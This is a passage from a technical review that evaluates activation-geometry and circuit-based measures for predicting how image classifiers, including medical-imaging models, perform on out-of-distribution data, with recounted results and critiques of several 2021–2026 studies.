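$$\frac{P\,(B/P)}{(C/A)(B/C)} = A.$$

The formula therefore describes how separable the training classes are, but it implies nothing about new data. If anything, it seems to imply that a low dimension is better, because it makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues predict that a higher dimension is better for new classes, since they hypothesise that strong compression is a sign of overspecialisation.

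Two versions of MobileNet, a small image network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, illustrate the difference. The newer version has a lower effective dimension than the older one (10.06 against 13.07) and a slightly lower utility (0.924 against 0.956). If both have the same radius, the newer version's critical number of neurons is 20% lower, so its ImageNet classes are easier to separate. It is also more accurate on ImageNet (75.3% against 74.0%). But when Chou and colleagues reused both versions for nine other tasks, the older one did better on seven.

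### Small networks trained on CIFAR-10

The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Chou and colleagues trained networks from the ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet families. For each architecture, they combined four learning rates, four strengths of the penalty on large weights, three random seeds and two optimisers, which gave up to 96 networks. All of the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, and their ID test accuracy ranged from 88% to 95%.

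The OOD data were photographs of different classes, either from CIFAR-100 or from ImageNet, reduced to the same size. The networks had outputs only for the ten classes they were trained on, so Chou and colleagues froze each network, trained a linear probe on labelled images of the new classes and used the probe's test accuracy as the network's OOD performance.

The participation ratio, the effective dimension and the utility correlated strongly and positively with OOD performance in every architecture. ID accuracy, sparsity and the average covariance between units correlated only weakly with it, and their correlations varied between architectures. These results held for ResNets of three depths, for both optimisers and for both sets of new classes. They also held when Chou and colleagues measured the activations on training images instead of ID test images. The within-class collapse measure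 NC1, scores based on the network's confidence, and numerical rank were less consistent. Numerical rank, which counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, predicted OOD performance well in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 with one of the optimisers.

The weak result for covariance counts against the idea that networks with less correlated units are more robust, although raw covariance also depends on activation scale. The participation ratio did well without GLUE's extra computation, so it is unclear how much weighting borderline images adds.

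High dimensionality is a sign of good generalisation only among networks that have already learned the task. Untrained networks have very high dimensionality and generalise poorly. Chou and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to models with similar in-distribution accuracy.

The correlations could also arise because the learning rate and weight penalty affect both the geometry and OOD performance. The measures would still be useful predictors, but a developer already knows the training settings and might be able to predict OOD performance directly from them. Chou and colleagues compare their measures with ID accuracy and other activation measures, but not with the training settings.

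### ImageNet models with two sets of weights

The second test used pretrained networks from the software library PyTorch, which offers an older and a newer set of weights for 20 image architectures. All the weights were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, so a developer would normally choose them.

For each set of weights, Chou and colleagues drew two ImageNet classes at random, took 50 images from each and computed the effective dimension and utility, repeating this 100 times. They chose the version with both higher dimension and higher utility if each difference exceeded the sum of the two versions' standard errors. Otherwise, they chose neither. They then trained linear probes on nine other image collections to see which version did better.

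The results table lists the rule's choices for 14 architectures, although the text mentions 15. Across nine collections, this gives 126 comparisons, and the rule was right in 92 of them (73%). Chou and colleagues compare this with a 37.22% success rate for choosing the version with the higher ID accuracy.

The two percentages do not seem to cover the same comparisons. No whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, but 67 out of 180 does, and 180 is 20 architectures times nine collections. A recount from the published accuracies shows that, on the 14 architectures where the rule gave a verdict, ID accuracy was right in 40 of 126 comparisons, or 32%, with one tie. The rule looks slightly better against this baseline than against 37.22%. The two counts also imply that ID accuracy was right about half the time on the other six architectures, so the rule may have given no verdict where neither version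 was clearly better.

The same recount gives the results for each collection. The last column shows how often a developer would have been right by always choosing the older weights.

| New task | Higher dimension and utility | Higher ID accuracy | Always the older weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 14 of 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Flowers | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Cars | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Plants and animals | 11 | 4 | 10 |
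| Aircraft | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Skin lesions | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| Textures | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Places | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Pets | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| All | 92 of 126 | 40 | 85 |

Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, only seven fewer than the rule. The rule also selected the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Its entire advantage comes from the other one, Wide ResNet-50, where the newer weights had the higher dimension and did better on eight of nine tasks.

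A developer could not have known beforehand that the older weights would usually be better, so it is unfair to judge the rule against the last column. But that column shows that the evidence is 14 decisions, most of them the same, rather than 126 independent ones. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to one family, RegNet. Chou and colleagues mention label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, as a typical change in newer training recipes. If one such change both compresses the classes and makes the activations less useful for other tasks, it could explain most of the result.

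The rule did worst on pets, where choosing by ID accuracy was right for 11 architectures. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so this task is close to what the networks had already learned, and strong specialisation in ImageNet may help.

Skin lesions were the only medical task, with 10,015 images in seven diagnostic categories. The rule chose correctly for 11 architectures and ID accuracy for two. But the two versions' accuracies differed by at most 3.4 percentage points, and in three of the 14 pairs they differed by less than 0.4, which is too little to rank the versions with only three repetitions of each probe.

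The rule was also right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks, but in only 12 of 27 for the three vision transformers. It failed most clearly on the largest transformer, ViT-H. There it selected the older weights, which had a dimension of 9.89 against 8.32 for the newer ones, but the older weights did better on only one task and tied on another. On plants and animals, the older weights reached 59.6% and the newer weights 69.8%.

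A larger difference in dimension did not make the rule more reliable. ViT-L had the largest difference, 9.56 against 6.49, and the rule was wrong on five of nine tasks. For ResNet-152, the dimensions were only 9.48 and 9.14, and the rule was right on seven.

The failures may be related to how the transformer weights were trained. Developers started with a network pretrained on other data, then trained only a linear output layer on ImageNet for the older weights but fine-tuned the whole network for the newer ones. A drop in dimension could therefore be a by-product of useful further training instead of a sign of overspecialisation. This cannot fully explain the failures, because the rule was right on seven tasks for ViT-B, the smallest transformer.

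The rule's standard errors reflect only the variation from which images Chou and colleagues drew. Repeating the draw 1,000 times instead of 100 would shrink these errors, so smaller differences would be enough to choose one model over another. The standard errors do not reflect how much the dimension would vary if someone trained the same network again, which matters more for judging a training recipe.

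Other activation measures, alone or in pairs, were right in 62% to 76% of comparisons, and some did slightly better than dimension and utility. Chou and colleagues take this as evidence that the geometry of activations is informative in general, and do not claim to have found the best measure. The top-scoring measure would probably be less accurate on new models, because part of its lead would be luck.

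The choice between versions also matters less when a developer can retrain the whole network. After full fine-tuning on flowers or cars, the older and newer weights reached similar accuracy, though accuracy sometimes rose faster at first with the older ones.

### Shifts that leave the classes unchanged

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by changes such as noise, fog, altered contrast and pixelation. The classes stayed the same, so the networks could use their own output layers instead of a probe. ID test accuracy was the best predictor of OOD performance on these images, though it did not always work. The link between high dimension and good performance did not hold for them, and Chou and colleagues describe it as specific to new classes.

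This limit matters for medical imaging because an acquisition shift also leaves the classes unchanged, so it resembles the corrupted images more than the new classes. This suggests that a developer who expects a change of scanner has no good reason yet to prefer the network with the higher dimension. Chou and colleagues did not test this, and a real scanner may change images in ways that artificial noise or blur does not.

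The use of probes is another reason for caution. Extra directions are likely to help a probe, which can pick out the useful ones. With a fixed output layer, they may do harm if they respond to features that a new scanner changes. The skin results have the same limitation, since the probes learned from labelled skin images. They concern reusing a photograph network for a medical task and don't show whether a finished skin classifier will work at another clinic.

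### Other measures for networks with a fixed task

Several studies have looked for activation measures that predict performance when the task stays the same. In *Understanding and Visualizing Generalization in UNets*, Rajagopal, Madala and colleagues (2021) trained a U-Net to outline the prostate in MRI scans. They trained it four times, each time with a different loss function (the formula that scores errors during training). They saved the network after each of 32 passes through the training data, which gave them 128 versions to rank.

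Their best measure compares activations on test scans with activations on training scans. At each layer, they treated the activations at each position as a separate data point, reduced each point to ten dimensions and estimated the density of training points around it. They multiplied this density by the size of the activations and averaged the result over positions and layers. This average had a correlation of -0.88 with the accuracy of the outlines, compared with -0.65 when they treated each layer's full set of maps as one data point.

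The negative sign means that networks did worse when their test activations looked more like training activations. Rajagopal and colleagues expected the opposite and do not explain the result. The size of the activations may change during training and affect the measure, which uses raw magnitudes. The 128 versions also come from only four training runs, so the measure may mainly reflect how long a network had trained, which the developer already knows. The test scans came from the same collection as the training scans, so the study does not show whether the measure predicts performance at another hospital.

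*Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) tested cosmology networks under a distribution shift. The networks learned to estimate two properties of the universe from maps made by one computer simulation, and were then tested on maps from a second. Their score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. A network trained on gas temperature maps scored 0.99 and 0.98 for the two properties on maps from the first simulation, but 0.16 and -10.61 on maps from the second. A network trained on total matter maps scored 0.99 and 0.98 on both simulations.

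Gondhalekar and colleagues then used the similarity score CKA to compare the layers within each network. In the network that failed, the layers were much more alike on the unfamiliar maps than on the familiar ones, as if those maps passed through almost unprocessed. In the network that succeeded, the similarities hardly changed. But they compared only two networks, and the temperature maps appear to differ more between simulations than the matter maps do, so the similarity of the layers may indicate a large shift rather than a fragile network. The comparison also requires maps from the new source, which a developer with only ID data does not have.

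Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, combine activations with weights. They multiply each activation by the weight of its connection to each unit in the next layer. The product is the connection's contribution to that unit, and it does not change if the activations and weights are rescaled by inverse factors. A connection counts as significant for an image if the size of its contribution exceeds a threshold based on the sum of all contributions to the receiving unit. They record how often each connection is significant for each class, then compare the classes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two classes use the same connections equally often. The method examines one layer at a time, unlike methods that look for circuits (the subsets of a network that carry a prediction).

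Training the image network InceptionV3 on ImageNet with correct labels raised the average divergence between classes from 0.008 to 0.365, while training with randomly shuffled labels raised it only to 0.012. Divergence also rose with training in ResNet-50, from 0.009 to 0.227, and in a vision transformer, from 0 to 0.121. On artistic and toy versions of the same objects, it was only 0.064 in the trained InceptionV3, 0.078 in the trained ResNet-50 and 0.034 in the trained vision transformer.

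Khaitan and Banerjee report that measures based on activations alone did not follow this pattern. The average distance between the activations of different classes was 29.6 in InceptionV3 with shuffled labels and 15.7 with correct ones, and in ResNet-50 it fell from 21.1 to 13.7 during training. Comparing the networks' output probabilities also gave inconsistent results.

Part of the problem is that raw distances depend on the scale of the activations. Khaitan and Banerjee also report the distance between classes divided by the distance within classes, which cancels any scale factor the two share. This ratio rises with training from 1.02 to 1.03 in ResNet-50 and from 1.10 to 1.34 in the transformer. In InceptionV3 it is still 1.01 with either kind of label, so scale does not fully explain the problem.

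The connection-based measure also has problems. As printed, the threshold for a significant connection is the sum of the contributions to a unit multiplied by the number of inputs. When that sum is negative, every connection to the unit counts as significant, because the size of a contribution is always above a negative threshold. The measure may therefore depend heavily on which units receive a negative total. Khaitan and Banerjee also proposed that a robust network should use its connections more consistently within a class, but in their tables all three networks became less consistent with training.

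Khaitan and Banerjee mainly compare properly trained networks with networks that are untrained or have memorised random labels. Accuracy on held-out images is already enough to tell these apart. They do not test whether the measure can rank good networks by their performance on shifted data, which is what a developer choosing between models needs.

### Blood-cell models on images from other scanners

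*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) compared 15 encoders on real medical images whose classes stayed the same. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of activations. Some of the encoders were pretrained on blood cells, some on tissue and others on general images. Sharma and Tapadiva froze each encoder and trained a small classifier, called a head, on its activations to recognise five types of white blood cell.

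The training images came from the Acevedo collection. The test images came from three others, Matek, MLL23 and Raabin, made with different scanners, stains and methods of preparing the blood. The score was macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each cell type. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

On held-out Acevedo images, all 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997 with a linear head. On the other collections they scored between 0.25 and 0.70, and their ranking changed. DinoBloom-L, an encoder built for blood cells, ranked first on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23, even though its pretraining data had included MLL23. It scored 0.552 there, while the best encoder, RedDino, scored 0.704. Larger input images improved DinoBloom-L's score, but it still trailed both RedDino and a smaller version of DinoBloom.

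The type of head strongly affected how well the ID ranking predicted the ranking elsewhere. For each type, Sharma and Tapadiva ranked the encoders on Acevedo and on the other collections, then computed the rank correlation. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both fit a flat boundary between classes. The nearest-centre head assigns the class whose average activations are closest, and the nearest-neighbour head assigns the label of the most similar training cell.

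| Head | Average ID score | Rank correlation, Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.990 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.990 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Nearest centre | 0.890 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.943 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

All four heads receive the same activations, so the differences come entirely from how each head processes them. Whether an encoder counts as robust therefore also depends on the head. This affects how to interpret Chou and colleagues' results, which come only from linear probes.

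Sharma and Tapadiva repeated the comparison with each of the four collections as the training source, which gave 12 pairs of source and target. The median rank correlation was 0.45 for logistic regression and 0.65 for nearest neighbours, and nearest neighbours did better in ten pairs. With logistic regression, the encoder that was best on the source was also best on the target in only four pairs. Because there were only 15 encoders, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one value.

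For a developer with only Acevedo images, choosing an encoder by nearest neighbours would have worked better than choosing by the linear head on MLL23, but worse on Raabin. On MLL23, the encoder chosen by nearest neighbours was 0.088 below the best one, and the encoder chosen by the linear head was 0.151 below. On Raabin, the gaps were 0.129 and 0.064.

The linear rankings may be weak partly because the encoders' ID scores were almost identical. When scores differ by at most 0.017, sampling noise can change their order. The nearest-neighbour scores were lower on average, which left more room for real differences. Lower scores are not enough to make the ranking more predictable, however, because the nearest-centre scores were lower still and predicted it less well.

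The near-identical scores may also explain why ID accuracy was a worse predictor here than on Chou and colleagues' corrupted images, where the networks' ID accuracies spanned seven percentage points. If so, ID accuracy is a reasonable guide to performance on a new scanner only when the candidates clearly differ in it, and activation measures would be most useful when the candidates are nearly tied. But the blood-cell study did not measure the dimension or utility of the cell classes, so we don't know whether Chou and colleagues' measures would have identified the better candidates.

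The study examined two other properties of the activations, using 11 of the encoders and images from all four collections. The first was how accurately a linear classifier could identify the scanner from the activations. Accuracy was at least 99% for every encoder, so it varied too little to explain which encoders lost most on other scanners, and its rank correlation with the loss was -0.09. The second was the overlap between the directions that distinguish scanners and those that distinguish cell types. This overlap ranged from 3% to 16%, and its correlation with the loss was -0.03.

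Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions that best distinguished the scanners and retrained the linear head. Scores on the other collections rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on Acevedo. The gain was 0.145 for DINOv2-S, a general-purpose encoder, but at most 0.05 for the DinoBloom models. The linear heads had evidently relied on these directions to some extent, but the amount of overlap did not predict which encoders this reliance would harm.

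Unlabelled images from the new scanner did not make selection reliable either. Choosing the encoder whose average activations shifted least gave a score 0.236 below the best encoder's, no better than the 0.235 gap from choosing on ID accuracy. Another measure, based on the output, is higher for encoders whose predictions are spread evenly over the five cell types. On a version of MLL23 with equal numbers of each type, the encoder chosen this way scored within 0.002 of the best. But normal blood is mostly neutrophils and lymphocytes. When Sharma and Tapadiva resampled MLL23 to match that mix, encoders that correctly gave uneven predictions ranked lower on the measure, and the gap rose to 0.290, almost twice the 0.151 from choosing on ID accuracy.

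## Comparing models by their internal circuits

Two networks can have the same activations on every ID image and still perform differently at a new hospital. Suppose one unit responds to a lesion and another to a text marker that technicians put on films with a suspected lesion. At the training hospital, the two units always have the same activation. Networks A and B are identical except that A's output uses only the lesion unit and B's uses only the marker unit. B misses every lesion at a hospital that doesn't use markers, but no measure based on ID activations alone can distinguish it from A, because all their activations and outputs match on ID images.

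The objection to activation measures is that they describe what a layer contains, but not which parts the network uses or how. A circuit, the subset of units and connections that produces a prediction, should supply that information. Chou and colleagues doubt that this helps in practice, because researchers have often struggled to find circuit-based signals that predict failure in deployment. Two studies from 2026 test whether circuits can provide such signals.

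### How researchers extract a circuit

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from vision transformers. These circuits consist of attention heads and feedforward networks, with each connection carrying the output of one component to the input of a later one. The direct way to measure a connection's importance is to replace the activation it carries with that activation's average over the dataset and record how much the network's output changes. This takes a separate run for each of the thousands of connections in a vision transformer.

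A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the changes together from the network's gradients:

$$\Delta_{u\to v} \approx (\bar a_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}.$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of component $u$ for one image, $\bar a_u$ is its average, $x_v$ is the input of component $v$, and $L$ is a score computed from the network's output. If the activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, cutting the connection should lower the score by about 1. In the example above, the marker unit's connection to the output would have no effect in network A and a large effect in network B. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so Peng and colleagues used a version that combines gradients from five steps between a neutral input and the real one.

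They tested whether a circuit is faithful to the network by keeping only the highest-scoring connections, replacing the rest with their averages and comparing the output with that of the full network. They averaged the mismatch over circuits of all sizes, with 0 meaning a perfect match. On ImageNet the mismatch was 0.732 for random connections, 0.325 for the method they used and 0.102 for the most faithful method, which they rejected as too slow. The circuits behind their results therefore only partly reproduce the networks. Even the method they used takes 13 times as long as an ordinary run, or about 1.6 seconds for 32 images.

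### Ranking networks before deployment

Peng and colleagues started from a vision transformer with random weights and five pretrained ones. They trained each with several learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties, adjusting either the whole network or only its output layer. This gave up to 144 networks for PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Training on each style and testing on each of the other three gave 12 tasks. In Camelyon17, the networks had to recognise tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, two of which supplied only test images. A third collection, Terra Incognita, has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations.

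For each task, they looked for connections whose strength correlated with OOD performance across the networks. The patterns differed between tasks, but connections in shallow layers consistently contrasted with those in deep layers. Their measure, dependency depth bias, expresses this contrast as one number, which is higher for networks expected to generalise better. It has three variants, called global, deep and out.

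The measure needs unlabelled images from the new source, so a developer who has only ID data cannot use it. A developer who has received images from a hospital could use it to choose which network to send there, but could also use confidence, for example through average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold on ID data and estimates accuracy as the share of new images whose confidence is above that threshold.

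The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with OOD performance. RankMe, the version of effective rank based on singular values, is the only one that describes activations alone.

| Training source → test source | ID accuracy | ATC | RankMe | Depth bias, deep | Depth bias, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch → photo | 0.821 | 0.371 | 0.568 | 0.877 | 0.891 |
| Sketch → cartoon | 0.882 | 0.712 | 0.440 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
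| Sketch → painting | 0.877 | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.893 | 0.895 |
| Photo → sketch | 0.885 | 0.406 | -0.450 | 0.929 | 0.913 |
| Photo → cartoon | 0.857 | 0.727 | 0.617 | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Photo → painting | 0.911 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| Cartoon → photo | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.661 | 0.769 | 0.856 |
| Cartoon → painting | 0.866 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Cartoon → sketch | 0.921 | 0.706 | -0.355 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
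| Painting → photo | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.768 | 0.672 | 0.868 |
| Painting → cartoon | 0.951 | 0.920 | 0.530 | 0.946 | 0.937 |
| Painting → sketch | 0.919 | 0.744 | -0.272 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 1 | 0.835 | 0.888 | 0.071 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 2 | 0.511 | 0.759 | 0.343 | 0.817 | 0.732 |

On PACS, circuits add very little to ID accuracy, which the developer already knows. The deep variant ranked the networks worse than ID accuracy did in five of the 12 tasks. The difference was at most 0.005 in two of these, but it was 0.173 for networks trained on paintings and tested on photographs. Over all 12 tasks, the deep variant averaged 0.875 and ID accuracy averaged 0.880. The out variant was worse than ID accuracy in only two tasks and averaged 0.896.

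RankMe was much less reliable. Its correlation with performance was negative only in the three tasks that used sketches as test images, where networks with higher-dimensional activations tended to do worse. One possible reason is that sketches are mostly blank, and variation in a network's response to them may have little to do with the class. A developer without labels would not know whether to prefer a high or a low value. RankMe was also a poor guide to performance on Camelyon17, where the classes stay the same and only the hospital changes. The correlations were 0.071 and 0.343, although these values come from images from the new hospitals and not from ID images.

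Circuit measures had a clearer advantage over ID accuracy on Camelyon17, especially at hospital 2. But ATC, a confidence measure, was nearly as good on this dataset. It scored 0.015 below the deep variant at hospital 1 and 0.058 below it at hospital 2, where ATC did better than the out variant. ATC also needs only one ordinary run of the network.

The best evidence for circuits is their consistency across collections. On Terra Incognita, the out variant averaged 0.84 over the 12 tasks, compared with 0.71 for ID accuracy and 0.36 for ATC. Over all three collections, the out variant did better than ID accuracy in 23 of 26 tasks.

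However, both the contrast between shallow and deep layers and the setting that separates them came from the same OOD results that the measure was then supposed to predict. The deep variant's average correlation was 0.853 at the best setting, 0.3, but fell to 0.788 at 0.2 and 0.743 at 0.4. ID accuracy has an average correlation of about 0.75 across the three collections, so a developer who guessed the setting wrongly could lose most or all of the advantage. A fair test would fix the design on some collections and apply it unchanged to others.

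The mix of networks also makes ranking easier. On Camelyon17, networks that started from random weights averaged 0.934 accuracy on ID images and 0.686 at the new hospitals, while networks pretrained with MAE averaged 0.912 and 0.836. ID accuracy ranks these two groups in the wrong order but the other four in the right order. Part of the circuit measure's advantage may therefore come from distinguishing networks that were never pretrained, which a developer can look up. Correlations within each type of pretraining would show how much of the advantage remains.

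### Monitoring a network after deployment

Once a hospital uses a network, it needs to notice when the network becomes less accurate on new images. Peng and colleagues propose detecting this with a circuit shift score, the distance between the network's circuit on in-distribution images and its circuit on new ones. Averaged over their tests, the score's correlation with performance was 34.1% better than that of existing label-free measures. The average gain for dependency depth bias was 13.4%.

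There are several ways to compute the distance. Some treat the connection strengths as one long list and compare two lists by their angle, rank correlation or overall difference. Others compare the circuits as graphs. The simplest graph distance, due to Jaccard, keeps the strongest connections $E_1$ and $E_2$ of each circuit and measures how few they share:

$$d = 1 - \frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}.$$

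If each circuit has 100 connections and 60 are common to both, the two circuits have 140 distinct connections in total and the distance is $1 - 60/140 = 0.57$.

The evidence is weaker than the number of test domains suggests. For Camelyon17, Peng and colleagues trained a network on 16 slides from two hospitals and treated each of the other 34 slides as a separate domain. Four of those slides came from the training hospitals and the other 30 from three new hospitals. Slides from one hospital share a scanner and a staining process, so a high correlation over 34 slides could reflect a few differences between hospitals. Similarly, the nine PACS domains were made by randomly splitting each of three styles into thirds.

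A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Peng and colleagues set theirs without labels from new hospitals by altering ID images with artificial styles, noise, blur and simulated weather. Three of these changes (frost, snow and defocus blur) also appear in their ImageNet test, so the threshold would be easier to get right there than in a test with unfamiliar changes.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) included the circuit shift score in a separate comparison, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* For vision transformers, the score's rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.98 on PACS, 0.81 on Office-Home (65 classes of everyday objects) and 0.70 on DomainNet (345 classes). But on DomainNet, the accuracy predicted from the score was off by an average of 10 percentage points, too much for a hospital that needs to know how large a drop in accuracy to expect.

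### The circuit alignment score

Banerjee and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no images from the new source. They reasoned that a network should generalise well if it uses the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and a different circuit to recognise horses.

They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, after some of its later stages. They then trained only the adapters and the output layer. To find the circuit for a class $k$, they set one adapter unit $u$ at a time to zero and recorded the average fall in the class's score $\hat y_k$ over images of that class:

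$$\Delta^{(u)}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\left[\hat y_k(x) - \hat y_k(x \mid u=0)\right].$$

On PACS, they kept the 30 units per layer with the largest effects, positive or negative. They zeroed these units again to see which units in the next layer responded, and drew a connection wherever the response exceeded a small threshold. In vision transformers, the circuits include attention heads as well as adapter units.

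Each class then has one circuit per style. A graph kernel, a formula for the similarity of two graphs, compares them on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between class $i$'s circuit in one style and class $j$'s circuit in another. With $c$ classes, the circuit alignment score (CAS) is

$$\text{CAS} = \bar S_{\text{same}} - \bar S_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\bar S_{\text{same}}$ is the average of the $c$ similarities with $i=j$ and $\bar S_{\text{cross}}$ is the average of the other $c^2-c$.

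Suppose two classes have same-class similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 and cross-class similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. The means are 0.7 and 0.2, so the score is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. If the two pairs of values were swapped, the score would be $-0.5$, meaning that circuits resemble those of the other class more than those of their own class.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that a useful measure must meet three conditions. It must respond to a change in wiring even if activations stay the same. It must treat same-class and cross-class similarities separately, since the average of all four values in the example is 0.45 both before and after the exchange. It must not rise when same-class similarity falls and cross-class similarity grows. CAS meets all three by design, while centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares activations by the similarities they imply between images, fails them.

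These conditions are necessary for detecting circuit robustness, which Banerjee and colleagues define by the circuits themselves, but not for predicting OOD accuracy. ID accuracy meets none of the conditions, yet it predicted OOD accuracy better than CKA did in their experiments.

Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 networks, using four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. They trained the networks on three PACS styles, averaged CAS over the pairs of training styles and compared the average with accuracy on the fourth style.

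| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out source images | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ATC | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Among models trained with the same objective, the rank correlation between CAS and OOD accuracy was still between 0.89 and 0.96, so CAS does more than distinguish training objectives. Chance differences between extracted circuits do not explain the result either. On PACS, circuits from different samples of the same style had an average dissimilarity of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different styles. The number of units to keep is another setting whose best value varied between collections, but on PACS the correlation stayed at 0.83 or above for anything from 16 to 164 units per layer.

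The comparison with CKA is weaker evidence. CKA needs matched images, but a photograph of a dog has no exact counterpart among the sketches. The paper also describes the calculation in two different ways. In the main text, CKA is applied to numerical summaries of the circuits, while in the appendix it is applied to activations in the penultimate layer. The gap between 0.88 and 0.58 therefore shows only that CAS did better than one ill-suited baseline, not how it would compare with, say, the effective dimension of the class manifolds.

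Correlations from the two circuit studies are not directly comparable either, because the studies ranked different networks trained on different combinations of styles. As a result, the correlation for ID accuracy on PACS was 0.73 in this study and 0.88 in *Inside-Out*.

### When rerouting matters

Banerjee and colleagues support their first condition with a theorem. For any measure computed from activations, they construct a rerouted circuit that the measure does not distinguish from the original, even though only the original is robust. In their proof, the two circuits agree on source data but not on all possible images.

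This restriction is essential because two networks that agree on every input have the same OOD accuracy, whatever their wiring. A measure that ranked one above the other would be wrong, so not detecting this kind of rerouting is an advantage. It is harmful only when networks agree on the available data but differ on new data, as when networks A and B give different outputs at a hospital without markers.

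CAS does not distinguish the two networks in that example. Suppose the developer has films from three hospitals and all three use markers. At every hospital, network A relies on the lesion unit and network B relies on the marker unit. Both circuits are perfectly stable, so both networks get the same score. If one of the hospitals did not use markers, B's circuit would change there and its CAS would fall. But B's activations would change too, and the developer would see its errors on that hospital's labelled films.

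A trained network has the same weights at every hospital, so its circuit can differ between two sets of images only if activations differ somewhere in the network. Measures that use only the penultimate layer may miss the difference, but measures that cover all the layers could in principle detect it. The practical argument for circuits is that they show which of the many differences in activations affect the output. Inspecting a circuit could also reveal that B depends on a marker without images from a second hospital, which a stability score requires.

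### What data and assumptions the alignment score needs

CAS requires labelled images from several sources, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as a prediction from the trained weights alone. The method extracts a separate circuit for each class in each source and compares the circuits across sources, so a developer with data from only one hospital could not use it as intended. When Banerjee and colleagues tested it with a single source, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy was only about 0.39 to 0.52.

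A developer with labelled images from three hospitals can train on two of them, test on the third and repeat this for each hospital. This measures performance at an unfamiliar hospital directly instead of inferring it from circuits. It takes more training runs, but extracting circuits also takes a lot of compute, at more than 6,000 runs per class for a ResNet-50. None of the 23 methods compared with CAS works this way, so it is unclear whether CAS would improve on it.

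Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by CAS approaches the ranking by OOD accuracy as the number of sources grows. The proof depends on an assumption that they tested but did not prove. Let $g(\ell)$ be network $\ell$'s average accuracy over all possible sources and $\overline{\text{CAS}}(\ell)$ its average score over them. They assume that

$$g(\ell_i) > g(\ell_j) \implies \overline{\text{CAS}}(\ell_i) > \overline{\text{CAS}}(\ell_j)$$

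for every pair of networks. This is already the claim that CAS ranks networks correctly, given unlimited sources. What the proof adds is that an average over $M$ randomly chosen sources approaches the average over all of them. The probability of putting two networks in the wrong order by CAS is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2},$$

where $m$ is the difference between their average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this difference from source to source. With three sources, $m=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is 0.33. If $m$ is 0.05, the bound is 1.33, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Nor are a developer's hospitals a random sample. They may share a scanner supplier or a referral system that the next hospital does not.

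Banerjee and colleagues support the assumption by proving that a network with perfect accuracy on all sources must have robust circuits. The proof requires every two sources to have some possible images in common, but by their own measurements, photographs and sketches in PACS hardly overlap. Choosing a network also requires the converse, that robust circuits lead to good accuracy, and network B is a counterexample. The assumption therefore rests mainly on the observed correlations, which are high but come from natural images and drawings.

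Banerjee and colleagues did not test CAS on medical images. Its circuits begin at adapters in the later stages of a frozen network, so CAS can detect a scanner effect in the early layers only if the effect reaches those stages. The method also adds and trains adapters, so it cannot score a finished clinical network without altering that network.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

Circuit extraction estimates or tests what happens when part of a network changes. This gives causal evidence about which connections produce an output, but not about why a network fails on OOD data. Peng and colleagues found that the balance between shallow and deep connections correlates with OOD performance. To show that this balance causes good performance, researchers would have to change it in a network and check whether OOD accuracy also changes.

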